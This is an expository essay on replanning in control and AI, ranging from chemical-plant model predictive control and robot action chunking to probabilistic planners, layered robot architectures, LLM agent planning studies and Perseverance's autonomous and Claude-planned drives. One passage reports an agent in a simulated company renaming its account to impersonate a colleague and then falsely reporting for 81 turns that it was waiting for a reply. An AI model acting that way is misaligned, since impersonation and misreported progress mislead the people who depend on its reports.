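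The optimal controller pulls the lever in the first step even though this is as likely to make things worse as better. It then measures which way the quantity moves, so it can use the lever properly in the second step. Bar-Shalom and Tse found that this lowers the average cost over 10,000 simulated runs by 27%, to 17.60.

In the other six cases the controller had some idea of the lever's direction, so it used the lever for its immediate effect and learned about it as a side effect. Simple replanning came within 0.5% of the optimal cost in five of these cases and within 5% in the sixth. An algorithm that Bar-Shalom and Tse had designed to put an approximate value on probing did much better than replanning when the lever's direction was unknown, with a cost of 18.70, but slightly worse in all the other cases. They suspect that replanning did well partly because the task was so short.

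This blind spot may do little harm when ordinary action is informative anyway. It does more harm when the default that looks sensible is to do nothing, and the agent learns nothing from it. A company that never tries a higher price because it expects to lose customers will not find out whether it would have lost them.

### Chemical plants and robot arms

The chemical processing industries were the first to adopt receding-horizon control on a large scale. Hovd described it in 2004 as their most popular advanced control technology, and in 2015 Mayne still named the process industries as its largest user. Mayne insists that a controller must always respect physical limits, such as how far a valve can open, though some theoretical work ignores them. But if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no controller can guarantee that the state of the plant, such as its temperature, will stay within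 limits, so designers may instead require it to do so on average or with high probability.

Mayne also doubts that process control can use some of the more ambitious proposals, which he considers too complex and computationally demanding even after researchers simplify them. Optimizing over every possible policy is impractical, so researchers often fix most of the policy in advance. In one common form, each action is u = v + Kx, where K is a fixed correction for the current state and the planner chooses only v.

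Robotics has recently arrived at a similar scheme through neural networks that learn from human demonstrations to move robots in chunks of several movements. Black and colleagues call the length of the chunk, H, the prediction horizon, and the number of movements the robot carries out before switching to a new chunk, s, the execution horizon. Often s is about half of H. The execution horizon corresponds to the five-step gap in the boat example, although fast local feedback and safety monitoring may continue during it, as *Physical AI* explains. In practice the gap is longer because the network also takes time to compute. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) puts the worst case at the execution horizon plus the computing delay. With an execution horizon of 25 movements, each lasting 20 milliseconds, and a delay of six steps, a robot could be acting on an observation 0.62 seconds old.

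More frequent correction was always better in the boat example, but with chunks it has a drawback, because two consecutive chunks may follow different strategies. Suppose one chunk would take the arm over an obstacle and the next would take it underneath. If the robot switches halfway, the arm jerks, and the resulting motion may be unlike any the network was trained on. Averaging the two chunks doesn't solve the problem, since the averaged path may run straight into the obstacle. A shorter execution horizon creates more opportunities for such switches, but a longer one makes the robot slower to respond.

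Real-time chunking, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduces this conflict. The robot computes its next chunk while carrying out the current one. It freezes the movements it will have made by the time the computation ends and fills in the rest to fit them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. Movements in the old chunk that the robot could still change also guide the new one, with less weight the further ahead they lie.

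Black and colleagues measured the trade-off on 12 simulated tasks that involved throwing, catching and balancing, with noise added to the robot's actions. They created this benchmark because little moves by itself in most existing ones, so robots can score almost perfectly while replanning rarely. Each chunk had eight actions, and the researchers ran 2,048 trials for every setting. With real-time chunking, the success rate rose steadily as the execution horizon shortened. It also rose with one rival method, which samples many candidate chunks and needs much more computation. The other methods, which switched chunks abruptly or averaged them, did not benefit fully from more frequent updates.

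They also ran 480 trials with a real two-armed robot, on tasks such as lighting a candle with a match and making a bed. Real-time chunking completed tasks faster than the usual approach of pausing between chunks, even when the researchers excluded the pauses from the timing. It kept its speed when they added up to 200 milliseconds of delay. Averaging chunks under the same delays made the arms shake so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

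In real-time chunking, fitting each chunk to the previous one raised the network's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. A follow-up, *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025), moves this work into training and conditions each new chunk only on the movements the robot is already committed to.

Unlike a controller in a chemical plant, these networks have no explicit model, cost function or terminal cost. The real robot planned one second ahead on tasks that could last up to five minutes. Frequent replanning made its movements more reliable, but its plans were too short to keep it working towards a made bed, so that direction must have come from its training and instructions.

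## Where replanning fails and how often it pays

A planner that looks far ahead and replans often can still fail because of a single irreversible step, meaning an action or outcome after which no later plan can reach the goal. Replanning also takes time, and an agent that changes course may waste the work it has already done.

### FF-Replan and dead ends

In 2004 the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition set problems in which actions had uncertain effects. A robot might drop a block, for instance, or a lorry might end up in the wrong city. Most entries used the probabilities to work out what to do. The winner, FF-Replan, ignored them. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe its method:

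1. Replace each uncertain action with a certain one, by keeping its most likely outcome and deleting the others.
2. Give the simplified problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance.
3. Carry out the plan until something unexpected happens.
4. Plan again from the new situation.

A later version keeps all the outcomes but turns each into a separate action. If a robot hand sometimes places a block and sometimes drops it, the planner gets one action that always places the block and another that always drops it. It can then use whichever suits the plan, as if it could choose the outcome.

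Each program had up to 30 attempts at each problem. On the 14 problems about stacking blocks and delivering boxes, where a failed action does little more than waste time, the competition version succeeded in every attempt on 12 and failed the other two, apparently because FF was too slow. The later version succeeded in every attempt on all 14. Yoon and colleagues also ran it on the problems from the 2006 competition, which it had not officially entered, and it beat the official winner on eight of the nine types of problem. These results strongly support replanning where surprises do little harm.

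The 2004 competition also had problems with dead ends, situations from which the goal can't be reached. The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts on three of these problems.

| Problem | FF-Replan in the competition | Later version | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks that may explode | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Driving when only one of two routes has spare tyres | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with a risky option of moving two discs at once | 0 | 11 | 17 |

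The competition version dropped the explosions and punctures from its model because they were unlikely, so it could not plan around them. The later version kept them in its model, but its planner could always assume the harmless outcome. The rivals did even worse on the exploding blocks, so planners that reason about probabilities could not yet handle that problem either.

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, objected that such competitions gave little information about problems where a careful planner can avoid a dead end that a replanner would reach. Their standard example is a car on a triangular road map, where the direct route has no spare tyres and the longer route has plenty. A replanner that assumes its tyres will hold takes the direct route, and a puncture there leaves it stranded.

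Yoon and colleagues largely agreed, writing that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. Their planner succeeded in 82% of attempts on the 2006 tyre problems, but many of those problems needed no careful choice of route, and on the others it seems to have succeeded by luck.

### A shortcut taken 20 times

A small risk adds up when an agent takes it repeatedly. A delivery robot, for example, might save time by crossing a frozen pond, where the ice holds 90% of the time and otherwise the robot sinks. If it crosses on each of 20 deliveries, its chance of surviving them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and on average it completes about eight.

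Replanning after every crossing makes no difference, because the robot first observes the ice failing when it sinks, and by then it has no decisions left to make.

Even a robot that knows the odds can choose badly if it plans only one delivery at a time. If a delivery across the pond is worth 1 and a slower one by the bridge is worth 0.8, this robot compares an expected 0.9 with a certain 0.8 and takes the pond every time. A robot that plans for all 20 deliveries also counts the later ones it would lose by sinking. The pond is then better only when the deliveries after the current one are worth less than 1 in total, so the robot should use the bridge for the first 18 deliveries and the pond for the last two. This gives an expected total of 16.1, compared with 7.9 for using the pond every time.

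### Planning for what might go wrong

One remedy is a contingency plan, which has branches for different outcomes. The robot could test the ice at the edge and turn back if it cracks. But the number of branches grows quickly. With three possible outcomes at each of ten steps, a complete plan would have to cover 59,049 sequences. In Engineers Ireland's *Algorithm lets planning systems generate backup plans efficiently*, Brian Williams of MIT says that anyone who planned for every contingency would "go nuts". His group developed a system that plans for some contingencies and guarantees that the risk of failure stays below a limit the user sets.

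*Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, compares replanning with three alternatives, using a rover as the example. It lists four problems with replanning: processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends. Conservative plans, which leave generous margins of time and energy, are wasteful. Flexible plans, which leave some details open, are useful but limited. Plans with branches are "very difficult" to make.

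Sometimes no plan is completely safe. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, point out that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions can fail or resources are limited. A planner can then look for the policy most likely to reach the goal, rather than the shortest plan. With that aim, the robot would take the bridge every time.

Yoon and colleagues suggested improvements to FF-Replan that need less computation. In hindsight optimization, the program draws many random futures, makes a plan for each and takes the action that most often comes first in those plans. Each future fixes in advance what will happen, so the planner can no longer assume whichever outcomes suit its plan. They also tried rollout, which simulated FF-Replan as the policy, and a prototype significantly improved results on the 2006 exploding blocks problems.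 Both methods keep replanning but add an estimate of what could go wrong before the agent commits to an action.

An agent can also keep its options open by preferring steps it can reverse and making sure before each risky step that a safe alternative will remain. The terminal set in receding-horizon control serves this purpose. An agent can apply such a rule only to dangers in its model, so a robot that does not know ice can break has no reason to prefer the bridge to the ice.

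### The cost of changing course

Even where every mistake is repairable, an agent can replan too often. In the earlier boat example, correcting the course every k steps gave an average squared error of (k + 1)/2. Now let each correction also cost 8, to cover the planning. The average cost per step is then

(k + 1)/2 + 8/k.

This is 9 if the agent corrects at every step, 4.5 if it corrects every four steps and 9 again if it corrects every 16. If the gusts are twice as strong, the error term is four times as large and the best interval falls from four steps to two. In general, the best interval is about √(2c)/σ, where c is the penalty for each correction and σ is the standard deviation of a gust. Replanning more often is therefore better when planning takes less effort or the world changes faster.

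David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied the trade-off between sticking to a plan and reconsidering it in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Their simulated agent moved around a grid and scored points by reaching holes, which appeared and disappeared. Bold agents finished each plan before making another, and cautious agents reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, then measured each agent's share of the available points. Bold agents did better in a slowly changing world, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed fast and planning was quick, because bold ones kept walking towards holes that had gone. A bold agent also improved if it reconsidered whenever its target disappeared, which requires far less planning than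 reconsidering at every step.

Changing a plan can also disrupt other people's work. Many factories plan production several weeks ahead and revise the schedule every week, a practice known as rolling scheduling. For example, a factory might need 10 units this week, 10 next week and 9 the week after. Each production run costs 15 to set up, and storing one unit for a week costs 1. The cheapest schedule is to make 10 units now and 19 next week, which costs 39.

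A customer then raises the third week's order from 9 units to 11. The cheapest schedule is now to make 20 units this week, none next week and 11 the week after, at a cost of 40. Keeping the old timing and making two extra units next week would cost 41. So a small change to the third week's order doubles this week's run and cancels next week's, for a saving of 1. If suppliers have already sent materials, or staff have arranged their shifts, the new schedule probably costs more than it saves.

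Production planners call this instability nervousness. They can limit it by freezing the first weeks of the schedule, or by programming the planning software to penalize each change so that it makes only those worth the disruption. But freezing makes the factory respond late to important changes.

Language-model agents can perform worse when they replan too often. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B make a new plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. They ran each version 100 times in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a maze-like search task where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Performance peaked at intermediate intervals in both. The games paused while the model planned, so planning time does not explain why replanning at every step did worse. In the search task, agents that replanned at every step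 backtracked the most, which suggests that they kept switching between routes. Paglieri and colleagues think that longer and more distracting records of past reasoning may also have contributed.

Asking models to plan only when necessary did not solve the problem, because they tended to plan always or never. Training worked better. The researchers trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on examples of play with occasional planning, then rewarded it for success and penalized it for the length of its plans. It slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model that lacked this training, with a reward of 0.387 against 0.379, and produced 85% less text. When they trained the smaller model with rewards alone, it did worse when it planned than when it didn't.

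### How often language models need to replan

Many language-model agents work one step at a time, in a pattern called ReAct. The model reasons about the situation, takes an action such as a database query, reads the result and reasons again. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes a trade-off between this approach and planning everything first. Committing early makes an agent's behaviour more coherent but leaves it fragile when something unforeseen happens. Deciding later makes it more robust but takes more computation and can make it less coherent.

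The survey cites *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), which challenges the usual preference for planning one step at a time. The experiment tested four models on questions that required several searches, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. In one setup, the model chose each search after seeing the previous result. In the other, it planned all the searches in advance and replanned only if one failed.

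Planning in advance was about as accurate as working step by step in most of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and it typically used a half to a third as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). On one set of database questions, GPT-4.1-mini answered 80.4% correctly with full plans and 80.6% step by step, but the full plans used about 44,000 input tokens per question, compared with 119,000. The largest advantage for working step by step was with Qwen3-235B on questions about Wikipedia, where the model scored 61.5%, compared with 51.7% with full plans.

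Gemini-3-Flash did much better with full plans on some databases, scoring 84.5% on one of them, compared with 69.1% when it worked step by step. Working step by step, it repeated a failed search word for word at least once on 29% of those questions, compared with 2% when it planned in advance. Otani and colleagues suspect that writing a new plan all the way to the answer encourages a model to rethink its approach, whereas choosing only the next step encourages it to try the same thing again.

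These agents still used feedback, so the result does not support open-loop execution. Otani and colleagues suggest that full plans are considered brittle partly because many earlier experiments gave the agent no way to replan after a failure. The tasks also made recovery easy, because a database does not change while the agent searches it, a search does no damage, and a failed search usually returns an error or nothing. A plausible wrong answer would not trigger replanning. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to remain useful for exploration and in very uncertain environments.

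*M-Plan* (2026) describes a system for household and puzzle tasks that gives the agent hints only at selected steps. It reports a higher success rate and lower token use than a rival that gives guidance at every step.

### Plans that agents do not follow

A plan doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked models to write a plan and then gave it to a ReAct agent running on the same model. On three of their four benchmarks, the agent carried out the planned steps in order in 12–45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but 5–21% of those with six or seven. These figures are rough, because the program that checked the runs agreed only modestly with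 human judges, who agreed no better with each other.

Oota and colleagues then built separate programs, called executors, that each enforce a different kind of plan. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the ReAct agent with a plan succeeded on 48% of ALFWorld tasks, and the best executor succeeded on 92%. Much of this gain probably comes from extra attempts. The best executor makes several plans, runs each one separately and has a judge pick the best run, which is possible only if the agent can start afresh each time. An executor that divided the task into subgoals succeeded on 84% with a single attempt and 96% with three retries. When the model chose the kind of plan itself, it succeeded on 72%.

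Comparing two of the executors tests replanning more directly. One follows its original plan to the end, and the other revises the remaining plan as it goes. The table shows their percentage success rates, with the replanning executor first.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 63.3 / 55.6 | 66.2 / 55.0 | 55.0 / 51.5 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 5.3 / 4.8 | 3.2 / 3.6 | 11.4 / 14.7 |
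| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 39.5 / 37.2 | 23.9 / 30.3 | 17.0 / 24.7 |
| WebArena (websites) | 38.9 / 37.2 | 31.5 / 36.4 | 36.4 / 29.0 |

Replanning did better in seven of the twelve comparisons, including all three on ALFWorld, where an agent has to search rooms for objects. Two of the three models repaired more software with a fixed plan. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the table gives little support for a general rule that more replanning is better.

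On ALFWorld, Oota and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's rating of a plan and whether the agent completed the task.

### Checking progress without replanning

An agent can check its progress at every step without making a new plan each time. PLANEX did this for Shakey in 1972 by testing whether the conditions for the rest of its plan still held. *ProLoop* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its system sets one subgoal at a time, such as heating a mug, and lists the conditions that would show the subgoal is complete. After each action, a small trained network checks each condition against the agent's information and labels it supported, unresolved or contradicted.

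If every condition has support, the system moves on to the next subgoal. If one is contradicted, or the last action was invalid, the system sends the model a description of the problem and requests a correction. Otherwise the model continues without intervention.

On 134 ALFWorld tasks, ProLoop with the small model Qwen3-14B succeeded 96.5% of the time, compared with 83.6% for ReAct, the best of the four other methods tested with that model. ProLoop took 10 actions per task, compared with ReAct's 15, and used less than half as many tokens. The gain was smaller with the stronger GPT-5.6, where ProLoop succeeded 97.5% of the time and the best other method 92.5%. A physical robot using ProLoop completed 18 of 20 trials of making breakfast or tidying a table.

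Zou and colleagues also removed only the progress checks, and success with the small model fell to 85.1%. The model then moved on before finishing a subgoal 16% of the time, which never happened with the checks in place. Success also fell, to 86.6%, when a language model judged the conditions instead of the trained network, so frequent checks help much less when they are unreliable.

Such checks belong to the software around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this software to the controller in a feedback loop. The model receives only what the software passes on, so a more capable model cannot by itself make up for missing feedback.

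Agents also overlook feedback they do receive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence against a mistaken belief had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents respond to such evidence in general.

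In one example, taken from elsewhere, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have changed the account name back. Restoring the agents' own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have carried out again.

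## Layered architectures: fast reactions under a slow planner

The third premise of the reply is that fast, simple controllers can act while a planner is still computing. Roboticists arrived at such designs after building robots in the late 1980s that had no planner and only reacted to their surroundings. When they discovered the limits of this approach, they added a planner back above the reactive controllers.

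### Robots without planners

The best-known reactive design was the subsumption architecture, which Brooks introduced in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). The sense-plan-act design divided a robot's software into sensing, planning and acting, so the robot could do nothing until every part worked. Brooks instead divided it into layers that each produce a behavior. The bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and the one above that makes it head for distant places that look reachable. An engineer can test the bottom layer on a real robot, then add another layer without changing the first.

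To steer around obstacles, the robot treats every point its sonar detects as pushing it away. The force falls with the square of the distance, so a point one metre away pushes four times as hard as one two metres away. The robot adds these forces to a pull towards its intended heading and moves in the resulting direction, which requires no map or plan.

An upper layer takes control by replacing signals inside the layer below, which keeps running. If the upper layer produces nothing in time, the lower layer's signals go through as usual and the robot still behaves sensibly, though less capably. Premise 3 relies on this property. Brooks's original list of eight levels of competence included route planning at level 3 and plans for changing the world at level 6, though a year later he was arguing that plans were of no use to a robot.

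Subsumption robots were fast. According to Gat, they were "zipping around the lab like R2D2" while robots of the older kind were still planning. The most ambitious was Herbert, meant to find soda cans in an office and bring them back. Gat calls its capabilities impressive but says there is no record of Herbert completing the whole task without a mistake. No later subsumption robot had matched it by the late 1990s.

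Gat quotes a critique by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who blamed the connections between layers. Because upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, a small change to a low-level behaviour could require redesigning the whole controller. Brooks had proposed that behaviours communicate through the world instead, each reacting to the effects of the others. Hartley and Pipitone found that this seldom helped, because very similar situations can call for different actions. For instance, a robot at a door should act differently depending on whether it is on its way in or out, but it cannot see which.

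Tooth, a 30 cm long robot finished in 1989, was more reliable than Herbert with only two 8-bit processors and about 2,000 bytes of memory for each. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb used as a beacon. Rocky III did something similar outdoors a year later. Both robots ran many dozens of trials without failing. Their upper layers sent inputs to the lower layers instead of overriding the lower layers' results, so a programmer could use a lower layer without knowing how it worked inside. Gat points out that Herbert had a much harder job, since it used vision to find its cans, so the comparison is weak evidence about which way of connecting layers is better.

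Tooth and Rocky III had one serious drawback: to give them a different task, someone had to rewrite the control program.

*Integrating Deliberative Planning in a Robot Architecture* (Elsaesser and Slack, 1994) gives everyday examples of what a purely reactive agent cannot do. It will not check the fuel gauge before a long drive, move into the right-hand lane well before its exit, or collect the right tools before setting out to repair something. These actions make sense only in light of what comes later, which a purely reactive agent does not consider.

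Planners of the period had trouble with simple repetition. A robot walking to a door repeats the same step until it arrives, but a planner that has to list every step and its outcome cannot tell in advance how many to list. Elsaesser and Slack concluded that a robot needs a layer between planning and reaction, so that the planner can treat "open the door" as a single action.

### Controller, sequencer and deliberator

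Around 1991, three research groups more or less independently built robots with much the same three parts. James Firby first described the design in his 1989 thesis. Gat, who developed one of the three systems, thinks the groups converged because of the kinds of information a robot has to store. Algorithms that store nothing go in the controller, those that store information about the past go in the sequencer, and those that predict the future go in the deliberator.

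Bonasso, Firby and colleagues give typical cycle times for 3T, their version of the layered design, in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*.

| Layer | Stored information | Job | Cycle time in 3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | None, or only for a moment | Connects sensors to motors | Milliseconds |
| Sequencer | Memory of the past | Selects and adjusts the controller's behaviours | Tenths of a second |
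| Deliberator | Predictions of the future | Plans and does other slow computations | Seconds to tens of seconds |

The controller contains a library of feedback loops for tasks such as following a wall or going through a doorway. Each pass through a loop must finish within a short, fixed time. Anything the controller remembers should normally expire quickly, so that outdated information can mislead the robot only briefly. Gat also wants the loops to "fail cognizantly", meaning that they detect their own failures. Nobody can write a loop that always works on a real robot, but if a loop reports its failures, the other layers can respond.

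The sequencer chooses which loops to run and with what settings. A fixed list of steps would be as unreliable here as an open-loop plan, so the sequencer stores procedures whose steps depend on conditions. Elsaesser and Slack give a procedure for opening a door. If the door is unlocked, the robot grasps the handle, turns it and pulls. If the door is locked, the robot takes a sledgehammer and pounds until it detects that the door is no longer closed. Finding a stored procedure is much quicker than searching for a plan, but if the sequencer has none for the task, it can only report a failure.

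The deliberator does the computations that would delay the other layers. It runs alongside them, and the robot may switch behaviours several times before the deliberator produces a result.

These layers are fast or slow only in relation to the environment. If the surroundings changed slowly enough, or the planner were quick enough, a designer could put the planner in the controller and return to the old sense-plan-act design. Gat keeps the two apart because nobody had managed to build a planner fast enough for realistic environments. A route planner that takes ten seconds is too slow to steer a robot through a crowd, but it might be quick enough for a robot moving slowly across an empty warehouse.

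Designers made different choices about which layer should be in charge. In 3T, the planner makes a plan and has the sequencer carry it out task by task. In Gat's ATLANTIS, the sequencer runs the robot and sends the deliberator specific queries. Gat attributes the difference to the languages used to write the sequencers. 3T's language was suitable for representing plans, while his was more convenient for programmers. The two approaches can be combined, because the ATLANTIS sequencer can request a complete plan and then execute it.

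Bonasso and colleagues illustrate the division of work with a simulated robot that does repairs outside a space station. When the robot finds that an attachment point is broken, the sequencer picks another from a list and sends the robot there. The planner then adjusts the schedule for the rest of the day. Sometimes the new position is also convenient for the next job, and the planner drops a move from the plan. If an arm fails, the sequencer switches to another arm and the planner reassigns later tasks. After enough failures, the planner abandons the plan and sends the robot back to its dock.

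The researchers later connected the same planner and sequencer, almost unchanged, to two real robot arms in a laboratory. Within a month, two people had the arms replacing parts without remote control on a mock-up of the station.

Two of the four applications that Bonasso and colleagues describe did not use the planner. One was Chip, a robot that picked up hundreds of pieces of trash and ran for several hours at a time with only the lower two layers. The experiments therefore provide more evidence that the fast layers work than that they work well under a planner.

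Some layered designs are open to the objection that Agre and Chapman made to replanning after failures. *Planning to Behave*, by Arkin and MacKenzie, describes AuRA, in which the planner selects and adjusts a set of reactive behaviours, then leaves them to run. It makes a new plan if they cannot reach the goal. Elsaesser and Slack wanted their planner to act sooner. Whenever a new observation contradicts the plan's assumptions, their program works out the consequences for the remaining steps, so it can predict a failure before it happens. It then replaces only the steps that depend on what has changed. They had not yet tested this with a sequencer when they published the design.

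### Alfred at the 1993 robot contest

Gat's main example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot about 30 cm across with a ring of twelve sonars. It competed in two events at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1993 contest.

One of the controller's loops ran constantly to prevent collisions. A single sonar reading of a nearby obstacle slowed Alfred down, and an obstacle very close in front stopped it. Alfred sped up again only after a series of clear readings, so it stayed slow in cluttered places even when smooth surfaces made many of the sonar readings wrong.

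If the obstacle was on one side, the controller turned the robot the other way. If it was straight ahead, the controller had no information for choosing a direction, so the sequencer chose one.

Another loop followed walls by keeping a steady distance from them. A missed echo could make the wall seem suddenly far away, and a simple loop would then turn the robot towards the wall until it crashed. Alfred's controller ignored any reading much longer than the last known distance. If the robot went more than two metres without a valid reading, it stopped. The controller could therefore detect that it had lost the wall without help from the layers above.

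Alfred came second in the first event, in which it had to escape from a room full of furniture and then cross an area scattered with boxes. The door could be in any of three places, and it opened between one and three minutes after the start. Alfred wandered for a minute to work out its position in the room. It then went to the centre and headed for each possible door in turn, moving on to the next if it had not got out within a time limit. The sequencer had to keep track of which doors Alfred had tried, but it made no plans.

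In the second event Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had an accurate map but did not know where in the maze it was starting from. All three layers contributed:

1. The controller turned the robot towards the nearest object and drove up to it.
2. The sequencer checked that the object was a wall by having the robot follow it for two metres.
3. As the robot continued along the wall, the sequencer recorded each turn.
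4. After every turn, the deliberator compared the sequence of turns with the map, until it matched only one place.
5. The deliberator planned routes to the coffeepot's possible locations and then to the delivery point.

Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although it had no sensor for coffeepots and someone had to tell it when one was near. One person wrote all the contest-specific software in three days.

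The deliberator tried every possibility, which was feasible because the maze was small. Gat regards the main advantage of the design as being that, with a good sequencer, very simple planning is enough to control a real robot on a complex task. But the maze was an easy test of premise 3, because the map was complete and accurate and Alfred could safely stop at any time.

### Driving on Mars

Mars rovers are a harder test because nobody can make the signals travel faster. Mars is on average about 225 million km from Earth, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates NASA's rovers. At that distance, a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way, and it can take 20 minutes when Mars is further away.

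Suppose a driver on Earth tried to steer the Perseverance rover using its camera images, with a 20-minute signal delay each way. An image of a dangerous rock would arrive 20 minutes after the rover took it, and the command to stop would take another 20 minutes to reach the rover. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) gives the rover's top speed as 4.2 cm per second. At that speed, the rover would travel about 100 metres between taking the image and receiving the command.

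The usual wait is much longer than the signal time. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA’s Mars Perseverance Rover Should Leave Past Space Probes in the Dust* describes a daily routine in which the team sends commands in the Martian morning and then waits for the rover's next report. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) describes a similar cycle for the older Curiosity rover, with separate teams planning further ahead. A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes, so even the longer signal time, 40 minutes there and back, is less than 3% of a one-sol cycle. The rest depends on when the rover can communicate and how long people take to analyse its data and plan.

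Perseverance copes with this delay by means of two faster layers on board.

| Layer | What it decides | When it updates |
|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | Goals, general route, forbidden areas | Usually every sol or every few sols |
| Onboard planner | When to do each activity, warm up equipment and sleep | Hourly while awake, and when activities do not go as expected |
| Navigation software | How to get round nearby obstacles | Every few seconds of driving |

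The navigation software, ENav, builds a height map from pairs of camera images and chooses a safe manoeuvre towards the goal (*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, 2020). It looks up to 15 metres ahead and checks the ground under each wheel (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, 2025). At top speed the rover covers 15 metres in about six minutes, so it could reach a hazard at the edge of this range before an image of the hazard had travelled the average distance to Earth.

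Benchmarks in *MLNav* (2022) imply that the main safety check takes about 4.5 seconds per planning cycle on a processor like Perseverance's. The rover moves less than 20 cm in that time. In the last of ENav's commissioning tests, engineers put the goal about 30 metres away, behind a rock, and the rover found its own way round.

The onboard planner has been in regular use since October 2023. Chien (2025) explains in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the rover's team previously had to allow generous margins of time and energy, because they could not predict exactly how long each activity would take or how cold the equipment would be. The rover was idle whenever things went better than expected. Now the onboard planner can start the next activity early or use the spare energy for an optional one. In its first 656 sols, it carried out 384 plans from Earth, or one every 1.7 sols, and revised its schedule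 10,688 times, or about 16 times per sol. To save computing time, it does not reconsider activities it has already scheduled.

Faster computing has greatly increased Mars rovers' use of autonomous navigation. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity had to pause for about two minutes per step when driving autonomously, whereas Perseverance usually computes while moving. NASA (2026) announced in October that Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. It had covered 45.22 km, more than 90% of it with autonomous navigation, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026).

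The clearest demonstration was Perseverance's drive to an ancient river delta in spring 2022. The rover covered 5,063 metres in 31 sols, more than in its previous 13 months on Mars, and its own software planned 94.8% of the driving. It once drove 700 metres over three sols without any new path from its drivers. If people had needed to approve every 15 metres in a separate daily cycle, the full 5,063 metres would have taken about 340 sols.

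Besides using the software, the team gained speed by cutting back on science and shortening the daily planning process. They also chose a route around a field of sand ripples, because the shorter route through the ripples would have taken more days of driving and carried a higher risk of faults. The slow planners on Earth thus kept the rover on ground where its fast layer worked well.

### A route planned by a language model

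On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Human drivers normally plan a route as waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, Claude analysed orbital images and terrain-slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced the waypoints itself. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude assembled the route from ten-metre segments, then criticized and revised its own work.

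Engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables, and they made small changes. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had worked without, showed more clearly where sand ripples bordered a narrow passage, so the drivers adjusted the route there. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

The rover's own software dealt with nearby obstacles during the drives, so Claude could plan the route slowly and did not need to react to anything along the way. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time they spend on route planning. But two drives, with people correcting the plans beforehand, are too few to show whether Claude's routes are as safe as those of experienced drivers.

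### What the fast layers need

The drivers' correction concerned sand, which Perseverance's navigation software cannot recognize as a hazard. Rankin and colleagues explain that the software assesses only the shape of the terrain, so people have to mark possible sand traps in advance. Rovers can measure wheel slip by comparing images taken before and after a movement, but this detects soft sand only once they are on it. Driving into sand can be irreversible, as it was for the Spirit rover, which got stuck in a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

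A slow planner can therefore rely on a fast layer only if someone can specify the local task in advance and the layer can detect when it is failing. Getting past a rock meets both conditions, because engineers can state how much height and slope the wheels can handle, and cameras can measure them. *Proposing new path-planning metrics for operating rovers on Mars* reports that if the software on Spirit, Opportunity or Curiosity finds no safe path, the rover stops and signals a fault, which its operators see the following day. Avoiding sand is just as easy to specify, but the rover may not detect that it is failing until it is too late.

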